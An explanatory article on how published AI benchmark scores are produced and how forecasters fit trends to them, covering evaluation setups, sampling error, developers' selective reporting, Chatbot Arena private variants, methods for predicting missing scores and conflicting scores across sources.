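# Forecasting AI benchmark progress from published results: what the numbers in model papers can and cannot show

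## How a published benchmark score comes about and how forecasters use it

A benchmark is a standard test for artificial-intelligence models, consisting of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, adds that the tasks must represent some capability, such as reasoning about science, and that a community of researchers must have adopted the test as a common way to compare models. The models discussed here are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and which can also operate software over many steps as "agents".

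When a developer such as OpenAI or Google presents a new model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores in a technical report, system card, model card or announcement (all called "release reports" here). Scores in these tables have risen over the years, and forecasters fit curves to them and extend the curves. This is a reanalysis of published results, since the forecasters use only scores that others have published and run no models themselves. How far to trust such an analysis depends first on how each score was produced.

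### From a question set to a cell in a table

GPQA Diamond is a good benchmark to follow because the test is simple and developers report it widely. It has 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing yields about 25%. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates reach 65%, while skilled non-experts with web access reach 34%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, reports a score of 96.0%.

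Evaluators put different text around the same questions. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares four widely used implementations. Only two of the four prompts tell the model to think step by step. The default temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks its next word, are 0.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. At zero, the model picks the most likely word. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has made public, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce on 198 questions.

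Evaluators can also set a recent model's "reasoning effort", which controls how long it reasons before answering. OpenAI says its scores are "the maximum at any effort". The highest of several noisy scores tends to be somewhat above the average that any one setting would produce over repeated runs. The effect looks small for this score, since Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% and 96.1% at two effort levels.

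The software around a model matters far more on benchmarks for agents, which require tools, than on GPQA Diamond, which does not. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, Epoch AI found that changing the agent software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15%. Limits on time, steps and memory also affect scores. OpenAI reports 5.5% for its older model GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of writing software exploits, but a footnote explains that the benchmark's 300-turn limit lowered the score and that the model reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Engineers at Anthropic describe a less visible problem, in which a brief spike in memory use shuts down a task that would otherwise have succeeded.

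The answers are then graded. For GPQA Diamond, a short program searches the output for the chosen letter, and an answer in the wrong format gets no credit. This is why Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% over 16 runs by Epoch AI, well below random guessing. Other benchmarks use a second language model as the grader, and the choice of that model affects the score. The connection to the model being tested can also affect the score. In Epoch AI's tests, some of the companies that host open models returned cut-off answers or error messages, and Epoch AI counted errors that persisted after retries as failures.

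A harness is the software that gives a model the benchmark's questions and grades its answers. For agents, it also supplies tools and manages context. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* that the benchmark defines what to evaluate and the harness defines how. The evaluation setup is broader than the harness and includes everything besides the model that affects a score: the prompt, worked examples, tools, number of attempts, reasoning effort, grading and benchmark version.

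Published score tables include few of these details. OpenAI's announcement gives no prompt, temperature or number of runs for the 96.0%. Such omissions are common. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered results in 31 reporting formats and found that, averaged over formats, 23% of records gave the temperature. The omissions matter because the evaluation setup can change the score. LLaMA 65B has been reported at both 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, because the evaluators used different harnesses.

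### Why forecasters use published scores anyway

Cost is the most obvious reason. Copying numbers out of release reports takes an afternoon, while IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that reproducing the results in that same collection would cost up to $370,000. That estimate leaves out agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which cost much more. Running one academic leaderboard for agents cost about $40,000 for 9 models and 9 benchmarks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

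Published results are also the only source for some scores. Epoch AI has not run PaLM or Gopher, two early Google models, because their developers deployed them only internally. An outsider who wants to chart those models has to rely on the scores their developers reported. The same is true of any model that a company has since withdrawn.

Published scores go back further than any current testing programme, and they remain after testing stops. Vals AI keeps its *GPQA Diamond* page as an archive but no longer runs the benchmark on new models because the benchmark is saturated, meaning that leading models score too close to the ceiling for the test to distinguish between them.

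### The usual procedure

Most of the forecasts built on such scores follow the same five steps.

1. Collect the scores. Epoch AI, for an index that combines 59 benchmarks, draws on its own runs, on public leaderboards and on developers' figures. Where a model has several scores on one benchmark, it takes the highest.
2. Attach to each model a release date or an estimate of its training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. A trend over time mixes together everything that improved. A trend over compute isolates one input, but often has to rely on an outsider's estimate of it.
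3. Transform the scores, so that a simple curve has a chance of fitting them.
4. Fit the curve.
5. Extend it to a future date or a larger amount of compute.

Step four may not find a trend. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to Epoch AI's scores against training compute. The fits showed a clear trend for GPQA Diamond but none for two mathematics benchmarks from the same database.

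The third step needs more explanation, because a straight line fits raw percentages poorly. Suppose the best score on some benchmark was 60% last year and is 80% now. A straight line predicts 100% next year and 120% the year after. Extended backwards, it soon falls below zero. The line also becomes inaccurate before it reaches impossible values, since a real score has to flatten as it nears the ceiling.

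*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) contains a simple model of why. Over the middle of its range a score rises roughly in line with capability. When the questions are far too hard it stays near 0%, and when they are far too easy it stays near 100%. An S-shaped curve joins these stretches smoothly:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

Here p is the score as a fraction, C the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α a slope that depends on how widely the difficulty of the individual questions varies. Solving for the exponent gives

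$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha(C-D)$$

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If capability grows steadily over time, the logit of the score rises in a straight line, and the forecaster can fit that line and convert the result back into percentages. Logits of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to scores of 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. In the example above, 60% and 80% have logits of about 0.41 and 1.39. Adding the same difference each year gives 91% next year and 97% the year after, which are at least possible scores.

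The transformation assumes a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, but many benchmarks have neither. For multiple-choice tests, Epoch AI first rescales the scores so that guessing counts as zero. It also corrects for known faults in the questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% across its three lower tiers. A forecaster who ignored this would see scores level off near 57% and might conclude that progress had stalled. After rescaling, Yi-34B-Chat's 15% becomes negative and so has no logit, while a perfect score has an infinite one. The analyst must drop such points or move them slightly inwards, and either choice can change the slope of the fitted line.

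A fitted curve always produces a forecast, even if the method forecasts badly. An analyst can check the method with a back-test, which fits it only to data up to some past date and compares its forecast with what followed. The same test can be run with compute in place of time. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict the performance of the one trained with the most. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. When the fit included only models below that range, the error grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable.

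### Sampling error, and what it leaves out

A score is also an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. What interests the evaluator is the model's average on that population, and a different draw would have given a slightly different score. If each answer is simply right or wrong, its variance is p(1−p), and averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true average, is therefore

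$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on 198 questions, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin on each side of the score for the usual 95% interval, here roughly 74% to 86%. For a score of 90% on 30 questions, the standard error is about 5.5 points and the interval runs from 79% to just over 100%, a sign that the normal approximation is inaccurate with so few questions.

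The six models in the GPQA Diamond row of OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%. If each score came from a single pass through the questions, the formula would give a standard error of about 2.3 points for the difference between the best and the worst, so even that 3.4-point gap would not be statistically significant. Miller recommends a more sensitive test, which compares two models question by question to remove the effect of variation in question difficulty. This test requires the models' individual answers, which release reports rarely include.

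As a score nears the ceiling, its standard error shrinks in percentage points but grows on the logit scale, where the forecaster fits the line. On 198 questions, the error falls from 2.8 points at a score of 80% to 1.4 points at 96%, while on the logit scale it doubles from 0.18 to 0.36. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, shows the effect in a toy model of capability scores, which are single numbers that summarise a model's results on many benchmarks. In the toy model, a 50% score on FrontierMath's hardest tier fixes the capability score to within about 0.75 points, but a 95% score fixes it only to within 4. The post warns against taking the exact curves seriously, but the loss of precision near the ceiling follows from the arithmetic.

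The formula assumes that the questions are independent. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may miss several questions. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was three times as large. Repeated runs average out the randomness in the model's answers but not the randomness in the choice of questions. In one of Miller's worked examples, repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance.

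The standard error formula leaves out most of what goes into producing a published score, including the prompt, the harness, memory limits, errors in the answer key and questions the model saw during training. It also leaves out the practice of reporting the best of several settings and developers' choice of which benchmarks to publish. LLaMA's two MMLU scores, for example, differ by 15 points, a gap that sampling error cannot explain on a test with thousands of questions. A small standard error shows that the evaluator asked many questions, so a forecaster who treats it as the whole uncertainty will draw intervals that are too narrow.

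### Four claims that one table may have to support

Analysts use the same column of numbers to support quite different statements, and each needs its own evidence.

- *What developers report.* "OpenAI published 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond." Anyone can check this against the announcement, and it carries no sampling error.
- *What models score under a stated setup.* "Astra answers about 96% of these questions correctly at its best effort setting." This calls for a description of the setup, an error bar and preferably a second evaluator. On GPQA Diamond the claim is in good shape, since Epoch AI found no significant difference between its own results and the self-reported scores of the models it compared.
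- *How capable models are.* "Astra reasons about science better than people with doctorates." The figures of 96% and 65% do not establish this. It also requires construct validity, which means that the test measures the ability it stands for, and Eriksson and colleagues count problems with it among the systemic flaws of current benchmarking. Picking one of four answers is a small part of what a scientist does.
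- *What future models will score.* "The best model will pass 90% on some newer benchmark by the end of next year." Here the analyst needs a trend, a reason to expect it to continue, and ideally a back-test. The forecast should also name the setup, because evaluators next year will use next year's harnesses.

A forecast of benchmark scores can be accurate even if the benchmark measures capability badly, because curve-fitting works on any scores that change smoothly. Forecasting what future models will be able to do requires both that the trend continues and that the benchmark is a valid measure of capability. A good back-test is evidence only that the trend will continue.

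## Which scores developers publish and which they leave out

Developers choose which benchmarks to run on a new model and which results to publish, so a forecaster who uses the published scores is working with a sample the developers chose. Selective reporting, which means choosing which results to publish based at least partly on how good they are, can distort a trend even if every published score is correct.

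### What 11 developers highlighted in 2025

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, catalogued the benchmarks that 11 developers put forward in 2025. They chose the developers by their standing on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and their inclusion in the Stanford AI Index's section on notable models. The group includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, four Chinese companies and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The researchers read the main announcement for each of 139 model releases and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned. They found 231 different benchmarks, and 112 of the announcements mentioned at least one.

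A count like this depends on how the researchers decide whether two names refer to the same test. They merged minor variants, such as "HumanEval" and "HumanEval Pass@1", unless the test itself worked differently. They counted different sizes of one model as a single release, but counted versions such as Pro and Flash separately if the developer made separate performance claims for them. Some benchmarks regularly release editions with new questions, and when an announcement didn't name the edition, the researchers inferred it from the release date and the footnotes.

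Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. For most of these benchmarks, a trend drawn from announcements would therefore cover only one company's models. The published percentages imply that about 17 benchmarks appeared in the announcements of six or more of the 11 developers. The most frequent was AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, while the fifteenth most frequent appeared in 16.0%. Thirty-six of the benchmarks came wholly or partly from a developer that evaluated its own models on them.

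These figures cover a single year, so they cannot show whether developers' choices are becoming more or less alike. They also make the choices look more scattered than they may turn out to be, because 28.1% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, and a second developer had little time to adopt a test published in November.

Baack and colleagues also excluded model cards and technical papers from their analysis, so a benchmark missing from an announcement may still have a published score elsewhere. This matters most for safety tests, because the researchers found none in the announcements but note that developers usually put such results in model cards.

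The dataset does not include results that developers obtained but did not publish. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now function less as standard measurements and more as "flexible narrative devices". Developers' scattered choices of benchmarks fit that interpretation, but a list of what they published is weak evidence of why they published it.

### How selection changes a trend

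The most familiar kind of selection is reporting only the benchmarks on which a model does well. Suppose every developer reported a certain benchmark last year, and the scores averaged 50%. This year's models average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, but only developers with above-average scores publish them. If the scores are normally distributed, those above the mean average 0.8 standard deviations above it, so the published scores average 64% and the gain appears to be 14 points instead of 10.

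If developers are equally selective in two years, the average published scores for both years are too high by the same amount, and the gain between them is correct. The slope of the trend is too steep only if developers become more selective over time. A curve through the record scores is less affected by this selection than a curve through all published scores, because a low score that a developer withheld would not have set a record.

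Developers also stop reporting benchmarks that their models have saturated. MMLU, the broad knowledge test from 2020, may be an example, since it was the most popular benchmark for fully open models in 2025 but ranked 35th for closed ones. When the leading developers drop a test, the published scores omit the flat top of its S-shaped progress curve. A forecaster who sees only the steep middle will struggle to locate the ceiling, and a straight line through those points will overshoot it.

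The bias is reversed when a forecaster averages all the benchmarks in each release report. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 70% on a newer one, for an average of 80%. Its successor scores 85% on the newer test, but the developer replaces the old test with a much harder one, on which the successor scores 30%. The average falls to 57.5% although the model has improved. An analyst can avoid this by comparing only benchmarks that appear in both reports, but there may be few of them, as with OpenAI's reports on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

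The remaining kind of selection is to run the same test several times and publish the best result. If the results of n independent runs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected value of the best one is

$$E[\max] = \mu + c_n\sigma, \qquad c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

Here φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The factor Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 runs all fall below x. The integral has to be evaluated numerically for most n, and gives these values:

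| Number of runs | Best run above the mean, in standard deviations | The same in points, if σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |

If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points above the mean on average. That standard deviation is plausible. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, say that randomness in a model's answers can change a score by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts. If these are typical differences between two runs, they correspond to standard deviations of about 0.9 to 2.7 points.

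If every developer published the best of five runs, all scores would be too high by a similar amount, and the measured gains from one model to the next would change little. But if older scores came from single runs and newer ones from the best of five, 2.3 points of the apparent progress would come from the change in reporting. Forecasters can rarely correct for this because release reports seldom give the number of runs.

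Choosing among several variants of a model is harder to judge, because one variant may really be better. Suppose the true scores of five variants have a standard deviation of 2 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points as well. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points (the square root of 2² + 2²), and the best of the five scores about 3.3 points above the average. Half the variance comes from noise, so on average half of this lead would disappear in a new test.

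### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena made selective reporting possible on a large scale, even though its ratings are third-party scores, meaning that someone other than the developer produces them. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model that accounts for the strength of its opponents.

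*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the Arena had let a small group of providers test many variants in private and make only the best one public, without disclosing this policy. Meta tested as many as 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest measured score would still be about two standard deviations above their average by chance.

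Frequent testing also gives a provider more data on what Arena users ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A provider with enough of this data could therefore climb the ranking without improving as much elsewhere.

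The Arena's organisers disputed the paper in a public reply, saying that any provider may submit models for testing and that the leaderboard shows only the score of the version the provider releases. The second point answers more of the criticism if the public rating uses only votes cast after the release, because the lucky part of the winning variant's score then disappears. If votes from the private phase also count, some of it remains. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one customers can use.

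Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose this stake. They began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in fewer comparisons than its closed rivals. Their main recommendation is that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, so that outsiders can see how many attempts preceded each published score.

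### Why a gap has no single explanation

Most scores are probably missing for more ordinary reasons. Evaluations cost money, especially evaluations of agents, and a small developer may run only the cheap ones. A benchmark may also not apply to a model, as with a chart-reading test and a model that cannot process images. Many benchmarks are newer than the models being compared. Of those highlighted in 2025, 71.9% had come out within the previous three years, so older models have no score on them unless someone tested them later.

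A table of published scores does not show whether a missing score was never measured or was measured and withheld. Suppose that ten models could have been tested, and the six with published scores average 70%. If the developers of the other four skipped the test to save money, those models might also average 70%, and so would the whole group. If those developers ran the test and hid poor results averaging 50%, the true average of the group is 62%. The table is the same in both cases, so adding more models or fitting a better curve would not show which one occurred.

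A missing score looks more suspicious when the developer reported that benchmark for its previous three models, rivals still report it, and no model is near the maximum score. The new model may have scored poorly, but the developer may instead have decided that the test was faulty. Someone would have to run the missing evaluation or see the developer's records to find out.

### Predicting the missing scores

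Researchers have also tried to estimate missing scores from published ones. BenchPress, a method Zeng and Papailiopoulos developed at Microsoft Research, starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. To build it, they collected scores from the release reports of a few recent models, added every rival model those reports mentioned, and repeated the process until no new models appeared. They then filled some of the remaining gaps from public leaderboards. As of May 2026, the table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of its cells had scores.

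The same model often has several scores on one benchmark, so the researchers set rules for which to include. They chose one standard setup for each model, usually the one its developer emphasised, and one standard version of each benchmark. For the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, they asked for one attempt at every problem with a standard agent harness. They excluded results from smaller subsets, majority votes or the best of several attempts. For many tests of reasoning without tools, they accepted a score obtained with tools if no other existed, and flagged the mismatch.

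Where sources still disagreed, the paper used the developer's announcement first, then its system card, technical report and model card, and leaderboards last. Its example record lists GPT-5.2's AIME 2025 score as 100%, from the announcement, and keeps the 99% from a model card only as an alternative. These rules exclude some best-of-several results, but they favour the document that a developer writes for publicity. It is unclear how much this matters, because the paper gives the share of scores from outside the developer as roughly half in one place and a fifth in another.

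After removing models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8, the researchers had 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the cells. BenchPress converts each percentage to a logit and rescales every benchmark to have the same mean and spread. It then predicts the value for model m on benchmark b as

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m-\bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_b-\bar{x}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

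The first term is the average of all known values. The next two adjust it for how well the model does in general and how high scores on the benchmark tend to be. The last two capture the model's particular strengths. Each model gets two numbers u, each benchmark gets two weights v, and the predicted score is higher where the model's numbers match the benchmark's weights. The computer finds the u and v that best reproduce the known values, with a penalty on large values of u and v, and converts the predictions back into percentages.

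The researchers used only two numbers per model because adding more made the predictions worse. They also found that two underlying factors explained over 90% of the variation in parts of the table that had no missing scores. This finding is weaker evidence than it sounds because those parts were small, such as 4 benchmarks for 42 models or 13 benchmarks for 6 models.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table, with a median error of 4.6 points. GPT-5.5 did about equally well, with a median error of 4.7 points, when shown the scores of five similar models under made-up names. With the real names, the error fell to 3.5 points, perhaps partly because GPT-5.5 had memorized published results.

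In a separate test, closer to forecasting, the researchers revealed a few scores for each of 27 models and predicted the rest, using only data on models released earlier. They reported a median error of 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, they counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are revealed, the median of all 25 errors is only the third smallest error among the 15 scores actually predicted. The drop from 9.2 to 2.6 points therefore overstates how much the predictions improved.

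BenchPress needs at least some scores on the benchmark it is predicting. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tried to predict scores using only a written description of the test. They gathered 2,290 results of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from research papers and used a language model to describe each task and setup, leaving out the dataset's name and any scores. GPT-5 then predicted each result, with an average error of 14.8 points on papers from 2025, compared with 23.0 points for always guessing the overall average. Seven doctoral students had an average error of 19.6 points on a smaller sample.

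A model might predict benchmark scores well because it has seen the papers that report them. When Park and colleagues let GPT-5 search the web, about 70% of the source papers became identifiable, so they replaced the open search with one that excluded those papers. They also had GPT-5 predict 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. The average error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 with web search, which suggests that its success did not come mainly from memory. Predictions this rough can help a researcher guess whether a planned test will be too easy, but they are of little use for filling gaps in a trend that rises by perhaps 10 points a year.

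### Whether the error carries over to unpublished scores

Checking a prediction requires a true value, so every error above comes from a cell with a published score. Forecasters want to fill the unpublished cells, and there are good reasons to expect larger errors there.

BenchPress's typical error on missing scores is probably higher than the headline figure, even if developers hid nothing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that it does worse for models and benchmarks with few known scores, for weaker models, and for models that resemble no other in the table. The median error was 3.8 points with stricter filters, which left a table nearly half full, and 4.9 points with no filter on the number of scores. Missing scores are most common in the sparse parts of the table, where BenchPress has fewer known scores to work from.

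Publishing only favorable scores would bias predictions of the missing ones upward. Suppose models' true scores deviate from the values expected from their other results by a standard deviation of 6 points, and developers publish only the scores that exceed those values. The published scores would then average about 4.8 points above expectations, and the unpublished ones about 4.8 points below. A method trained on the published scores would learn this inflation and overestimate the unpublished ones by about 9.6 points on average. Testing it on published scores withheld from training would not reveal the bias, because the median error there would be only about 2.6 points. Real selection is surely less extreme, but nobody can tell how much less from the published scores alone.

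Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented, and that BenchPress extends the public record instead of predicting what a controlled evaluation would find. Their data would allow a partial test for selective reporting. They record the source of every score and use leaderboards last, so a leaderboard score in their table usually marks a result they did not find in the developer's own reports. If BenchPress, trained on developers' figures, consistently predicted scores that were too high for these cells, that would suggest selective reporting. However, leaderboards also use different evaluation setups, which could themselves lower the scores. A cleaner test would be to run the evaluations for a random sample of empty cells and compare the results with the predictions.

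The forward test by Park and colleagues has a similar limitation, since all 79 of its results come from papers that somebody chose to release. The incentive there may even be the reverse of a developer's incentive to report high scores, because researchers who introduce a new benchmark have more to write about when GPT-4 does badly on it.

Predicted scores add no new evidence to a trend, even if they are accurate. BenchPress computes a missing score from published scores that the forecaster could already use, so counting the prediction as another data point overstates the sample size and makes the error bars too narrow. The predictions are better used to decide which missing evaluations are worth running.

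## One model, one benchmark, several scores

Many cells in a table of models and benchmarks are empty, but others could hold two or more conflicting published scores. The forecaster's choice of score can change a ranking or the slope of a trend. The size of the effect depends heavily on the benchmark.

### The published record for MMLU-Pro

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public site that gathers published scores from many sources and flags disagreements. One of the paper's worked examples is MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the knowledge test MMLU. In June 2026 the site held 5,079 MMLU-Pro results, which eight organisations had reported for 401 models.

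Almost none of these results included enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The researchers checked for only two settings, temperature and maximum output length, and 98% of the results lacked at least one of them. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark where both a developer and an outside evaluator had published a score, the developers' records contained none of the required settings, and the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Readers can therefore rarely tell from the public record why two scores differ.

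The site flags a disagreement when

$$\frac{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}{r} > 0.05$$

where s_max and s_min are the highest and lowest scores for the same model and metric, and r is the length of the scale. On a test scored from 0 to 100, the gap has to exceed 5 points. For MMLU-Pro, the site found 11 cases in which different setups produced such a gap and 6 in which different organisations reported one.

These numbers come from comparing only 12 of the 401 models, the ones with scores from both their developer and an outsider. Another 383 had only outsiders' scores, and 6 had only the developer's. MMLU-Pro is one of the most widely reported benchmarks, yet a study of whether developers' scores match independent ones would have only 12 models to work with.

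More models, 166 in all, had scores from two or more organisations, but many of those scores were not comparable either. The site does not compare scores whose metrics have different names, such as plain "accuracy" and "COT correct", which HELM, a Stanford evaluation framework, uses for correct answers after step-by-step reasoning. Across all benchmarks, the site had 181 cases with comparable scores from several organisations, of which 94 (51.9%) exceeded the threshold and 87 did not. Even if all 87 were on MMLU-Pro, the site would have compared only 93 models on that benchmark, including the 6 that diverged. The divergence rate on MMLU-Pro is therefore at least 6%, and may be much higher.

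Some of the flagged gaps may not be real. In the researchers' example, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while another evaluator, Arcadia Impact, reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes and the example does not specify one, so the two scores may belong to different models. The site also relies on software to match different names for the same model, benchmark or metric. The software can create a false gap by matching names that refer to different things, or hide a real one by missing a match. When the researchers checked 200 names of each type by hand, the software had identified 98.3% of the models correctly, but only 77.4% of the benchmarks and 86.7% of the metrics.

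The uniform threshold is also crude, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge, because it ignores sampling error. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a 2-point gap is larger than chance would normally produce, but the site does not flag it. On a competition with 30 problems, 5 points is one and a half problems, so chance can easily produce a gap that large.

The site takes its scores from Every Eval Ever, the collection by Batzner and colleagues, which held more than 200,000 results in May 2026. They note problems such as incompatible formats and missing settings, and point out that even the direction of a score can be unclear. For example, a score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test where lower is better but poor on most coding tests. They give every run its own identifier and keep conflicting scores, such as LLaMA 65B's two on MMLU, without trying to decide which is right.

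### Which gaps chance could explain

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some well-documented examples of conflicting scores. The report describes how Amazon trained an open model of that name, and its main table compares the model with nine others. The researchers copied scores for six of these from other publications and listed the source of each copied score in an appendix.

Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba, has three published scores on AIME 2025, the 30-problem competition test: 92.92% from Red Hat AI, 90.36% from NVIDIA and 89.48% from the car maker Li Auto. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has two on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations: 58.29% in NVIDIA's report and 45.34% on the benchmark owner's leaderboard.

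Sampling error works a little differently here than in a comparison of two models. The usual formula covers both the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers. When two evaluators put the same questions to the same model, only the second can separate their scores. If the model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, the variance of its score in a single run is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) \;\le\; \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

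where p is the average of the pᵢ. The left side is usually much smaller, because a model gets many questions right every time and others wrong every time, and those questions contribute no variance. The right side is the familiar formula, so it gives an upper limit. Averaging over k runs divides both sides by k.

None of the three AIME scores is a multiple of 1/30, so each must be an average over several runs. A score of 92.92% requires at least 8 complete runs (223 correct answers out of 240), and 89.48% requires at least 32 (859 out of 960). With 8 and 32 runs, the standard error of the difference is at most 1.9 points, and the 95% margin is at most 3.8. The 3.4-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is just within that margin, so chance could explain it, but only if the model's answers vary a lot from run to run. Chance is enough to explain the 0.9-point gap between NVIDIA's and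 Li Auto's scores.

Even a gap this small can change a ranking. OpenAI reports 92.5% for GPT-OSS-120B on the same test, so Qwen3.5 ranks above it with Red Hat's figure and below it with the other two, including NVIDIA's, which Chang and colleagues used.

The two Multi-challenge scores differ by 13 points, a gap that chance would rarely produce between single runs on a test with more than about 110 questions. A more likely cause is that the benchmark's owner replaced the judge model and changed 54 of the questions in February 2026. The leaderboard's 45.34% comes from the revised version. If NVIDIA used the older one, the two scores come from different tests.

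Reuel and colleagues found that three organisations had reported scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% on the aggregator site LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis. The 14-point gap is more than eight times its standard error, which is at most 1.7 points, so chance can be ruled out. Reuel and colleagues think different setups are the likely cause, but the public record does not show which settings differed.

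### Which benchmarks travel well between reports

GPQA Diamond is the best-documented case of agreement between developers' scores and those from independent runs. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about as wide a spread as it saw with a single implementation.

This evidence is limited, because 198 questions are too few to detect small effects. A change of prompt that added 3 points could easily go unnoticed. The finding does show that no common choice of prompt or temperature moved the score by 15 or 20 points. Chang and colleagues' report lists the same intermediate version of their model at 71.1% on GPQA Diamond in one table and 73.4% in another, which gives a sense of the ordinary noise. A forecaster who mixes sources for this benchmark should probably expect discrepancies of a few points.

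Agent benchmarks behave very differently. In Tau2-Bench, the tested model acts as a customer-service agent, and a second model plays the customer. Chang and colleagues ran the test with three Anthropic models as the customer and kept the tasks, tools and grader the same. The table shows the results in percent for two of the four models tested, GLM-4.5-Air and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super.

| Model playing the customer | GLM-4.5-Air, retail | Nemotron-3-Super, retail | GLM-4.5-Air, telecom | Nemotron-3-Super, telecom |
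|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0 | 68.2 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.8 | 82.2 | 25.7 | 57.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.7 | 86.4 | 32.7 | 72.4 |

GLM-4.5-Air gained 23.7 points on the retail tasks without any change to the model. The newest customer model produced the highest score in all 12 combinations of four tested models and three kinds of business. If the choice of customer model made no difference and the 12 comparisons were independent, the probability of that result would be (1/3)¹², or about 1 in 530,000.

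This is worse for a forecaster than random noise because evaluators tend to adopt newer models as simulated customers. If newer ones generally make the tasks easier, a trend in published Tau2-Bench scores will partly reflect improvements in the simulated customers rather than in the models being tested. Rankings were more stable than scores. The four models ranked in the same order on the telecom tasks under all three customers, although the leader on the airline tasks changed.

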